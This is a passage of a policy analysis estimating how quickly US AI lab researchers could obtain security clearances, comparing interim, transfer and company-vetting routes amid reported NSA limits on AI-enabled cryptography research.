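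The Energy Department's figures slightly support the claim. Between the first and last quarters of 2025, its reinvestigation decisions for contractors fell by 359 and its decisions on first clearances rose by 704. Even if each reinvestigation took as much work as a new case, the drop could explain only about half of the increase.

In 2026, continuous vetting began to add to the queue. Between March and June, DCSA's initial cases grew by 20,000 and its follow-ups to alerts grew by 18,000.

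So alerts caused almost half of that growth. The 18,000 extra follow-ups are more than twice the 7,716 reinvestigations that agencies requested in one quarter of early 2025, before requests collapsed. A follow-up may take much less work than a full reinvestigation, since it can focus on one arrest or debt, and DCSA hasn't published the hours each takes. But so few reinvestigations remain that another surge in alerts could delay a lab's first clearances more than ending reinvestigations would speed them up.

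## What quicker or lighter routes exist?

A lab researcher with temporary eligibility can start classified work months before the final decision, and one who already holds a clearance may be able to start within days. Most of the other routes either are for government staff or don't give access to classified information.

### Temporary eligibility

Temporary eligibility, still widely called an interim clearance, lets an applicant see classified information while the investigation continues. ODNI's *SEAD 8 Temporary Eligibility* sets the government-wide policy, and 32 CFR 117.10 applies it to contractors' staff.

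A lab doesn't have to request an interim clearance. According to DCSA's *Interim Clearances*, the agency routinely considers granting one to every applicant a cleared contractor submits. Its staff check the SF-86 and other government files, and decide at about the time the investigation opens.

In *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones found no published figure for how long this takes. Opening a case takes about three weeks on average, so a researcher whose form raises no concerns might hope to start within a month or two. Jones suggests asking the company's security officer how long its last five cases took. A lab new to classified work has no past cases to go by, but a more experienced contractor on the same project might share how long its own took.

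DCSA may grant temporary eligibility only if there is no evidence of adverse information that calls the person's eligibility into question. This test is harder to pass than the final one, in which an adjudicator can weigh a problem against mitigating evidence. The engineer with the $105,000 tax debt would probably get a final clearance, but she would probably have to wait for it because the debt is on her form. The researcher with parents in Chengdu has even less chance of an early start. The outcome is less clear for an applicant who ate a few cannabis gummies two years ago, but a lab shouldn't schedule work on the assumption that temporary eligibility will be granted. A refusal wouldn't end any of these applications, since the full investigation goes ahead anyway.

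Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility. It also opens less than a final clearance does.

| Material | Temporary Secret | Temporary Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Most classified information | Up to Secret | Up to Top Secret |
| Restricted Data, NATO and communications security information | None | Up to Secret, if the person already has a final Secret clearance |
| SCI and special access programs | The controlling agency decides | The controlling agency decides |

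The second row could be a problem for AI cryptography, since communications security includes the government's own codes and keys. Another part of the rule, on classified US cryptographic information, requires a final eligibility decision, a special briefing and a signed certificate, and lets an agency head add a polygraph. A researcher hired to look for weaknesses in a cipher the government uses may therefore be unable to start on temporary eligibility. Breaking foreign ciphers is more likely to involve SCI, so the intelligence agency would decide on access.

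The rule isn't entirely consistent. Its section on communications security allows someone with a temporary Top Secret clearance to access communications security information classified up to Secret, with no mention of an earlier final clearance. A lab should get a written answer from the agency before relying on this looser version.

Temporary eligibility lasts no more than a year unless DCSA approves an extension. The average Top Secret case takes 243 days, about four months less than that, but a slow case could easily exceed the limit. Temporary eligibility is also valid only at the agency that granted it and at others that expressly agree to accept it, under a separate regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Additional requirements by agencies*.

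If investigators find something worrying, DCSA can withdraw temporary eligibility before it decides the case, and the lab must then stop the person's access to classified information. The applicant can't appeal the withdrawal because it doesn't count as a denial or revocation. If DCSA later proposes a denial, the applicant gets a statement of reasons and the usual right to a hearing, but may spend a year or more without classified work in the meantime.

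When it grants temporary eligibility, the government accepts the risk that someone will learn secrets before investigators find a reason to refuse them clearance. The nondisclosure agreement binds that person for life, but they will still know what they read. The lab's main risk is losing someone the project depends on. If it builds a team of six around a cryptographer with temporary eligibility, and DCSA withdraws that eligibility in the fifth month, the other five may have to carry on without being able to ask the cryptographer about anything classified.

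If the person is one of the three officials whose eligibility supports the lab's facility clearance, and that clearance is also temporary, the lab must remove them from the post or lose the clearance. A lab would therefore do well to choose officials with uncomplicated histories, even if someone else is the more obvious choice.

### Preliminary determinations

A preliminary determination lets someone start a job before vetting is complete. The agency reviews the person's form, fingerprints and the results of a few checks that tend to turn up serious problems. The agency accepts the risk that the full investigation will find something those checks missed.

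A preliminary determination lets a person start work but doesn't give them access to classified information, which requires a favorable finding of eligibility. An engineer with only a preliminary determination could work in a government building but would have to leave the room when a classified discussion began.

These decisions averaged 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Both figures are well below the targets of 45 and 25 days for the end of fiscal 2028. The council also estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision.

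The figures are rough because agencies report them individually and measure them differently, and the Performance Accountability Council says only about half had responded in the latest count. The moderate-risk average fell from 26 days to 8 from one quarter to the next, which probably reflects changes in reporting and the backlog from the 2025 shutdown more than faster processing.

A preliminary determination is of little use to lab staff, because a private company can already put new employees on unclassified work. It might help if an agency wanted the lab's engineers in its offices or on its unclassified systems. Jones warns employers not to quote these averages to a manager waiting for a contractor's temporary eligibility, because they are for a different decision.

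### Hiring people who are already cleared

The fastest way to staff a classified project is usually to find someone the government has already vetted. Agencies call accepting an earlier finding reciprocity, or "transfer of trust". ODNI's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018) sets the requirements.

For contractors' staff, DCSA must use a current eligibility finding without further investigation or adjudication if the earlier investigation was thorough enough for the new job. This doesn't apply if there is significant adverse information that nobody has yet adjudicated. A person with Secret eligibility who needs Top Secret access still needs the deeper investigation.

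Transfers within the Department of War took up to two days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Jones reports that they had averaged one day for the previous 16 quarters. For example, a lab might hire a cryptographer from an Army contractor in early January 2027. If the cryptographer's Top Secret eligibility is in good order, the transfer could be finished that week, and the cryptographer could start after a briefing. A colleague whose first Top Secret case opened the same day would probably wait until about September.

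Moves between departments may take longer, and the council doesn't yet publish times for them. ODNI said at NISPPAC's March 2026 meeting that it was building a system, TORIS, to speed up transfers among intelligence agencies by letting them see each other's vetting records.

Before making plans, the lab's security officer should check the candidate's record. An entry of "No Determination Made" means the person has no current eligibility, often because they didn't answer a request from DCSA. The agency allows 15 days for most requests and 30 for a new SF-86, and usually restores the earlier determination once it gets the reply. An unresolved vetting alert can also delay a move, as ClearanceJobs reported in September.

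A lab can take on a cleared professor as a consultant rather than a full-time employee. The rule treats consultants as employees for security purposes. The consultant can normally see classified material only on the lab's premises or during an authorized visit elsewhere, so this works best if the lab has an approved place to store it.

Restoring access may be even easier for someone who previously did classified work at the same lab. The lab can do this without a new investigation if it ended the person's access only because a contract finished, and the person has stayed employed, is still eligible and has no new problems.

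Jones works for a job board that sells advertising to employers looking for cleared candidates, so the blog has an interest in recommending this route, but the figures support the advice. An AI lab's bigger concern is whether the cleared candidate knows the field. An experienced government cryptographer may need months to learn how the lab's models work, which could use up much of the time saved.

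The lab can't get around the shortage by clearing extra staff in advance, since contractors may not build up a "cache of cleared employees".

### Priority for named people

If only one cryptographer can do the work, the agency that wants it done can ask for that person's case to go first. Under President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances, an agency can grant temporary eligibility in exceptional circumstances, when official work can't wait, but it must then also speed up the investigation.

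The published averages don't list expedited cases separately, so there is no good estimate of how much time expediting saves. The savings could be large in adjudication, where Top Secret cases average 126 days against a target of 15. If the work itself takes roughly 15 days, most of that stage is waiting, and a person moved to the front of the queue could save three months.

Priority handling can get a case to an investigator sooner, but a former employer may still take weeks to reply. It also doesn't change the standard for eligibility, so a naturalized citizen with close family in Beijing would still have a difficult case.

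Giving some applicants priority adds little security risk, because investigators still do the full investigation. It does make other applicants wait longer. Moving ten people ahead of more than 100,000 others would hardly affect the wait, but priority would stop working if every lab called every researcher indispensable. A lab should give the agency a short list, with one sentence on what each person can do that nobody already cleared can.

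### One-time access for a briefing

Government personnel can get one-time access to classified information one level above their current eligibility, according to USALearning's *Granting One-Time Access*, part of a government training course. They might need it for a short project, a course or a visit to another organization. They can't get it again until 365 days after the debriefing that ended their last access.

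This doesn't help most lab staff, because they aren't government personnel and a researcher with no clearance has no existing level to raise. It could help government officials, for instance if one with Secret eligibility had to visit a lab to hear about a Top Secret result.

An agency that wants to warn an uncleared lab executive about a threat can remove the secret parts and give an unclassified briefing, which needs no vetting and may be enough if the executive mainly needs to know what to fix. It can also grant the executive access directly, or turn to the Department of Homeland Security.

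### The homeland security program

The Department of Homeland Security can clear people at companies that have no classified contract. President Obama created the wider program in 2010 with Executive Order 13549, which covers state, local, tribal and private-sector staff who need classified information. Access under the order is normally limited to Secret, though the sponsoring agency can approve a higher level in individual cases.

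A related program covers cybersecurity at companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. The department does much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. Under the eCFR definition, each company names a security contact, who must be eligible for access and who keeps the department informed about the company's cleared employees. The government counts information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, so a large AI lab can reasonably argue that it qualifies.

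The program is small. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, counts the private-sector clearances at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| Calendar year | Active clearances | Granted during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,819 | 256 |
| 2024 | 1,991 | 396 |

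If these are year-end totals, about 224 clearances ended in 2024. Clearing 50 people from one lab this way would equal an eighth of that year's new clearances. The inspector general was checking compliance with a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information and didn't tie the count to Executive Order 13549, so the count may leave out other people cleared under the order.

The program probably isn't much quicker, since applicants still need an investigation and a decision under SEAD 4. Its advantage is that the lab doesn't first have to win a classified contract. But the government then shares secrets with people at companies it supervises less closely than its contractors.

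This route suits people who need to receive warnings. For example, a lab's head of security could learn that a foreign service was trying to steal the lab's model weights. Researchers who will produce classified results of their own would be better off under a contract.

### Shortcuts for the company

Clearing staff quickly achieves little if the lab is still waiting for its own facility clearance. DCSA can, at its discretion, grant a temporary facility clearance while it finishes checking the company. The same limits on access to Restricted Data, NATO information and communications security information apply.

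An agency can also ask for a limited facility clearance, which covers one narrowly defined contract. The agency must show a compelling need and formally accept the risk. Such a clearance might suit a lab with a single cryptography project and no plans for other classified work. The lab must still meet the ordinary requirements.

If a cleared lab appoints a new chief executive who has no clearance, it can continue its work while the case is pending. Its board must formally exclude the new executive from classified information, and another cleared employee must take over the executive's security duties. The facility security officer and the head of the insider threat program can't use this exception.

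Congress has started a pilot program that lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems, so they don't have to build expensive facilities of their own. A start-up or a university group might benefit, but the largest AI labs are not small contractors. Since January 2026, contractors have also been able to approve some of their own storage areas for classified material by following DCSA's procedures.

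### Vetting by the lab itself

A lab can check its own employees without waiting for the government. This doesn't give anyone access to classified information, but many of a lab's most valuable secrets, including its model weights, aren't classified.

Just Security recommends matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do:

- **Most employees:** a check of immigration status and of government restriction lists.
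- **Staff who use unreleased models or run tests for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities:** a closer review of their foreign ties.
- **The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards:** a detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and an assessment adapted from SEAD 4, covering such matters as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

The SL5 Task Force's proposed security standard for AI has a similar structure, with graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. SL5, or Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers.

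For non-citizens, these checks would be part of a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for deciding who may use export-controlled technology and under what conditions. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Defense firms and chipmakers have used technology control plans for decades. The Commerce Department looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

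Controlled information is harder to secure at an AI lab than at an ordinary company. Recording who opens controlled files isn't enough, because a model may produce controlled information that was never in a file. A Just Security article therefore proposes that labs record what employees ask internal models and what the models produce. These records could catch an engineer who uses a model to get weapons information, but they would also contain employees' research ideas in detail, so the lab would have to protect them.

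Some employees would still need an export license. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions let labs share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules on military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for them. A lab might have to keep a Chinese researcher out of certain weapons-related tests while letting her do most other work.

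A lab can vet its own staff as quickly as it likes, but company-run vetting has weaknesses that a government investigation doesn't. The lab can't search classified intelligence files. It also can't save time by reusing an employee's SF-86, because its security officer may review the form only to check that it is adequate and complete, and may not share the answers within the company. An employee who fails the lab's check has no right to a hearing before an independent judge, so the lab would do well to set up its own appeals process.

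California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates the deeper checks. If an employer uses an outside firm's report on a person, it must:

1. tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover
2. get written permission
3. give the person the right to ask for a copy

Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a company shouldn't have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. He has a point, since a real foreign agent could learn from the assessment what investigators had noticed and missed.

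The right to a copy of the report also protects innocent people. A report might wrongly link a researcher to a Chinese military university because someone with the same name works there. If she can see the report, she can correct it with a few documents, but otherwise she may lose the job without ever knowing why.

Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state's procedural requirements for a small set of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would make the checks easier to run but their mistakes harder to find. A sensible compromise would be to let an independent reviewer see the full report and hear the employee's explanation. A lab could do its own research instead of hiring a firm, but other state rules on privacy and background checks might still apply.

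### The June 2026 memorandum

AI labs may get government help with vetting their staff under a memorandum President Trump issued on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, sharing threat intelligence and joint attack exercises.

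The officials' 120-day deadline was October 3. They were to work through the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, so the center is the natural place for a lab to ask what help it can get.

An agency could help a lab with vetting by checking names against intelligence files, helping to design the lab's questionnaire, or recommending who should have access to model weights. Checking names would be the most valuable, because a lab can't do it alone, but any mistakes the agency made would also be the hardest to challenge.

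None of this amounts to a clearance. The memorandum doesn't change SEAD 4 or the citizenship rule, and it gives companies and employees no right they could enforce in court. An agency could therefore help a lab vet a researcher who still couldn't see a Secret document.

The memorandum also calls on officials to start work on an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of outside experts who would help the government when needed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) points out that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would work. The reserve could one day give the government a list of people to clear before an emergency, but labs can't count on that yet.

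Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Crowell & Moring sees this provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A lab that lost its only classified contract in such a dispute could also lose its facility clearance, because it would no longer need one. Its cleared researchers would then have no classified work to do there.

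### How the routes compare

Non-citizens still need a limited access authorization to see classified information through a contractor. The other routes differ mainly in whether they give any access to classified information.

| Route | Speed | Information it can open | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary eligibility | No published average; possibly a month or two | Up to Top Secret, with exceptions | Excluded |
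| Preliminary determination | 24 days for high-risk jobs, 11 for moderate-risk | Nothing classified | Depends on the job |
| Transfer of trust | Up to 2 days within the Department of War | The person's existing level or below | Excluded |
| Priority for a named person | No published average | The level requested | Excluded |
| One-time access | No published average | One level above current eligibility; government personnel only | Excluded |
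| Homeland security program | No published average | Normally up to Secret | Excluded |
| Vetting by the lab | Up to the lab | Nothing classified | Included, though some need an export license |
| Vetting help under NSPM-11 | Depends on the partnership | Nothing classified | Not excluded by the memorandum |

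## How many AI lab staff could be cleared, and how soon?

Of every 1,000 research staff at a US AI lab, perhaps 270 could eventually get a Top Secret clearance, and only about 36 would have one within four months. Both estimates are rough. The first ranges from 72 in the low case to 609 in the high case, mainly because the labs don't publish how many of their researchers are US citizens.

### What the NSA is considering

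On December 6, 2026, Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research at AI companies. Two people familiar with the plans described them to Reuters, whose text appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under the possible rules:

- people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work
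- commercial users of AI would be less able to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking

The proposals follow months of private talks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reports that the labs told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had gone furthest, and Google less far. None had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it.

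Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that OpenAI also paused in November. VandeHei is less certain that every lab complied.

How many people would need clearances depends on how much of the cryptography research resumes. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small, dedicated team that coordinates closely with the agency. That could mean a few dozen people at each lab. Requiring clearances for everyone who trains or tests a model capable of code-breaking could mean clearing thousands.

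Reuters could not establish whether the government would make the rules binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Clearances are common for private-sector staff working on sensitive government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters said the plan could be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

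The rule would also need a legal basis. Research that a lab pays for itself is not obviously classifiable, and a company can normally sponsor people for clearances only if they will work on a classified contract. The NSA could solve both problems by giving the labs contracts for the research, but a lab could decline. The Commerce Department's export controls limit what foreigners can receive, so they wouldn't stop an uncleared American from trying to break a cipher.

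Informal pressure may be enough, since the labs seem to have stopped work at the NSA's request. VandeHei adds that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

### Who already holds a clearance

The labs don't appear to have published how many of their staff hold clearances. OpenAI has some cleared staff. In February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network and said that its staff with US clearances would work alongside government personnel, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's job notice for a clearance specialist doesn't give the number of cleared staff.

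Anthropic's position is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude, its model, was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks until the company's dispute with the department. Some of the people who supported it there may have worked for other companies. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to drop its products. If Anthropic has no classified contract left, the NSA might have to give it a new one or give its researchers access directly.

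Even an exact count would not show how many of these people could do the work, because an engineer who keeps a chatbot running on a classified network may know nothing about attacking ciphers.

### How many researchers are citizens

The best-known estimate, from *Voices of Innovation* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Just Security dates the figure to July 2023, but CSET chose the researchers by their papers from 2010 to 2021 and recorded where they worked as of September 2022.

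The 70 percent figure includes American citizens, so it is not the share of non-citizens. It includes a professor who came from Canada as a student and became an American in 1998. It also includes someone born in Ohio who took a master's degree at Oxford, because CSET counted any degree from abroad. CSET used public sources such as CVs and LinkedIn profiles and made no claim about anyone's immigration status.

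The sample also differs from the staff of an AI lab. CSET looked at 217 people who ranked in the top 100 for number of papers, citations or a combined measure of the two. About 74 percent worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired. Older immigrants have had more time to become citizens, so a lab staffed mostly by people in their twenties and thirties could have a larger share of non-citizens than this group.

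CSET cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top US AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible. But permanent residents normally have to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

Newer figures are closer to the right age group but still don't measure citizenship. International students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related doctorates from US universities over the last decade, according to the policy center NSPC Batten (2026). Most were presumably not US citizens when they graduated, but some have since naturalized and others have left the country.

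In 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers working in the United States had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States, according to data from the think tank MacroPolo reported in VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. The Chinese share was 27 percent in 2019. MacroPolo's figure for papers at leading conferences in 2024 is also 38 percent for China, but it appears to cover researchers everywhere, so it doesn't show that the share in the United States has stayed level.

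A first degree is a rough guide to nationality. Brookings gives the example of Ricky Wang, a core member of the team behind OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but a tally based on first degrees counts him as American because he went to Berkeley. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua University in 2005 and has been a US citizen for a decade would be counted as Chinese.

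If these errors canceled out, a little under 40 percent of a lab's researchers would be citizens, but there is no good reason to think they cancel out exactly. The estimate below therefore uses 50 percent, with a low case of 30 percent and a high case of 70 percent.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government has already cut one lab's foreign staff off from their company's models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees.

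Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it disabled its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's less powerful Claude models stayed available. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also removed the requirement for "deemed exports", meaning releases to foreigners inside the United States.

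The restriction lasted 18 days and was lifted only for those models. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

A clearance rule could exclude more people than an export restriction, and for longer. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so an engineer with a green card can usually work on controlled technology but can't get a clearance. Commerce could end its restriction with one letter, while a researcher who must first become a citizen may need years to qualify for a clearance.

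### An estimate for 1,000 researchers

Suppose the government wanted 1,000 research staff at US labs to hold Top Secret clearances, and none of them had one already. Every percentage below is an assumption. The cases and figures in earlier sections make some more plausible than others, but none comes from a survey of lab staff.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens, as a share of all staff | 30% | 50% | 70% | Inferred from data on degrees |
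| Willing to apply, as a share of citizens | 60% | 75% | 90% | Guess |
| Sponsored, as a share of those willing | 50% | 80% | 100% | Guess; depends on what the agency wants |
| Straightforward, as a share of those sponsored | 70% | 80% | 90% | Judged from the guidelines and published cases |
| Refused or withdrawn, as a share of contested cases | 67% | 50% | 33% | Judged from published cases |

A contested case here means one with a serious problem to resolve, such as parents in China, a large tax debt or recent drug use. The other cases are straightforward, and the estimate assumes they all succeed.

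Some citizens would decline to apply. They might dislike the questionnaire, want to keep using cannabis, object to working for a spy agency or be unwilling to submit their papers for review. A lab could get more of them to apply by offering more pay or by making the clearance a condition of the job, though such a condition might lead some people to resign.

| People remaining at each step | Low | Central | High |
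|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| US citizens | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Willing to apply | 180 | 375 | 630 |
| Sponsored | 90 | 300 | 630 |
| Straightforward cases | 63 | 240 | 567 |
| Contested cases | 27 | 60 | 63 |
| Contested and eventually cleared | 9 | 30 | 42 |
| Refused or withdrawn | 18 | 30 | 21 |
| **Eventually cleared** | **72** | **270** | **609** |

In the central case, 10 percent of applicants fail, compared with a failure rate of about 2 percent across all clearance applications and reinvestigations. Lab staff will probably fail more often than average because more of them have close relatives in China. As a rough indication, 50 of the 217 leading researchers in CSET's sample (23 percent) came from China, though the share may be smaller among those who are now citizens.

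The low and high cases are deliberately extreme, since the low case assumes that everything goes badly and the high case assumes that everything goes well. The true number is more likely to be near the middle, but the middle estimate is also a guess.

### How many could be working, and when

The timing estimate starts from the 243-day average for an industry employee's first Top Secret clearance. DCSA doesn't publish how cases are spread around that average, so the estimate relies on a second set of assumptions, which apply only to straightforward cases. Contested cases probably won't finish within a year, since even the automation engineer whose case Judge Harvey decided waited 441 days.

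| Assumption about straightforward cases | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final clearance by day 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final clearance by day 120 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Final clearance by day 243 | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| Final clearance by day 365 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Granted temporary eligibility by day 30 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Granted temporary eligibility by day 120 | 30% | 60% | 80% |

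The central assumptions imply an average of roughly 230 days for straightforward cases, which is consistent with 243 days for all cases together.

A person can start work with either temporary eligibility or a final clearance. If the two are independent, the number working on a given day is:

straightforward cases × [T + (1 − T) × F]

T is the share granted temporary eligibility by that day, and F is the share with a final clearance. On day 120 of the central case, this gives 240 × [0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15], or about 158 people. Without temporary eligibility, the number is 240 × 0.15, or 36 people.

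| Day | Low, final only | Low, with temporary | Central, final only | Central, with temporary | High, final only | High, with temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 170 |
| 120 | 3 | 21 | 36 | 158 | 142 | 482 |
| 243 | 25 | 37 | 144 | 202 | 425 | 539 |
| 365 | 50 | 54 | 216 | 230 | 539 | 561 |

Temporary eligibility makes a large difference in the first few months but very little after a year. In the central case, it more than quadruples the number of people working on day 120 but adds only 14 by day 365, and those 14 would be about to reach its one-year limit.

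For cryptography, the "final only" columns may be more realistic, because temporary eligibility may not cover communications security information or SCI. If the NSA required final clearances and polygraphs, a lab that applied on January 4, 2027 could expect about 36 of its 1,000 researchers to be working by May 4, perhaps fewer.

The calculation leaves out other delays. It assumes that the lab already has its facility clearance and a place for classified work, and that everyone's case opens on the same day. It also excludes people who lose temporary eligibility partway through. A lab starting with neither the clearance nor the workspace would be later on every row.

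### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time while keeping the others at their central values shows how much each affects the estimate that 270 people are eventually cleared.

| Assumption changed | Cleared at the low value | Cleared at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens | 162 | 378 | 216 |
| Sponsored | 169 | 338 | 169 |
| Willing to apply | 216 | 324 | 108 |
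| Straightforward cases | 255 | 285 | 30 |
| Refusals among contested cases | 260 | 280 | 20 |

The number of staff who could be cleared depends most on the share who are citizens, and the vetting standards have little effect. If adjudicators approved every applicant, only 30 more people would get clearances. Relaxing the rules on cannabis or debt might persuade some reluctant citizens to apply, but it wouldn't help the 500 staff who aren't citizens. The share who are citizens also has the largest effect on how many people are working with temporary eligibility on day 120. Varying that share across its range changes the number from 95 to 222, while varying the share granted temporary eligibility changes it from 97 to 199.

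However, the ranking depends on the ranges, and sponsorship could fall far below 50 percent. If the NSA wanted only 20 people from the 1,000, the citizenship requirement would affect who could be chosen but would hardly limit the total, because the lab could easily find 20 citizens.

On the central assumptions, a lab's existing 20-person cryptography team would include ten citizens, of whom seven or eight would apply for clearances. Even if the NSA sponsored all of them, about seven would eventually be cleared, and only about four by day 243. The lab could hire cleared cryptographers from elsewhere to fill the gaps, but it would have lost roughly two-thirds of the people who knew the work.

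### Would 2,000 new cases overwhelm the system?

At the central rate of 300 sponsored people per 1,000 research staff, the labs would need about 6,700 research staff to produce 2,000 cases. That caseload is probably larger than the NSA is considering, so it is a reasonable test of capacity.

| Comparison | National figure | What 2,000 cases would add |
|---|---|---|
| Open initial investigations, June 2026 | 121,000 | 1.7% |
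| Investigations of all kinds, fiscal 2025 | About 2,719 a day | Less than one day's work |
| Top Secret investigations, fiscal 2025 | About 391 a day | About 5 days' work |
| DCSA adjudications, fiscal 2025 | About 1,980 a day | About one day's work |
| Industry Top Secret cases awaiting investigation or adjudication, February 2026 | 7,900 | 25% |

The first four rows suggest that 2,000 cases would barely affect the national queue. The last row is more concerning if DCSA has a fixed group of staff for industry's Top Secret cases, because their workload would suddenly rise by a quarter. There could also be local shortages, for example of investigators around San Francisco or of polygraph examiners.

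The time each case takes would generally be a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. A lab that sponsored only ten people would still face the 243-day average. Much of that time is spent waiting in an existing queue, so adding investigators just for AI labs would not help much unless the labs' cases also moved to the front.

The small numbers make that possible. If DCSA gave priority to all 2,000, it would put about five days' worth of Top Secret investigations ahead of everyone else's. The government could decide this was worth it.

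### Are the findings dangerous enough to justify the rule?

The argument for requiring clearances starts from the fact that the cryptography flaws are real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

The labs also accept that few people should see the details. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. If the labs disagree with the rule's supporters, it is about who should choose the people with access and by what standard.

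A government investigation can use intelligence files that a lab can't search. Its checks on people's finances could also be useful, because anyone who knew about the weak algorithms before the warning could have made a great deal of money by betting against Bitcoin. Bitcoin relies on cryptography, and Wheatley reports that it lost more than 20 percent of its value after the warning.

But clearances protect mainly against insiders. VandeHei describes a fear of theft by China, and Chinese hackers who broke into a lab's servers could copy the findings whether or not the researchers had been through an investigation. A rule on clearances would therefore need to come with strong computer security, which might protect the findings more than the clearances would.

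OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told *The a16z Show*, a podcast, that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what and when. He was speaking about government control of the research in general, not necessarily endorsing a clearance requirement. OpenAI might also find such a requirement easier to accept than a competitor would, since it already has cleared staff and an office to process more.

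Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

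Soghoian is probably right that the secret can't last forever, but the government may only need it to last until banks, hospitals and everyone else have moved to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will surely take longer. Secrecy could prevent a lot of damage if a foreign lab would need two more years to find the same weaknesses, but it would achieve little if the lab needed only three months. Nobody has published good evidence on how long it would take.

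Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones. These presumably describe general ability, and China's position in cryptography could be better or worse. Still, one of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. Waiting for an average Top Secret clearance would take 2.7 times as long as the estimated lead.

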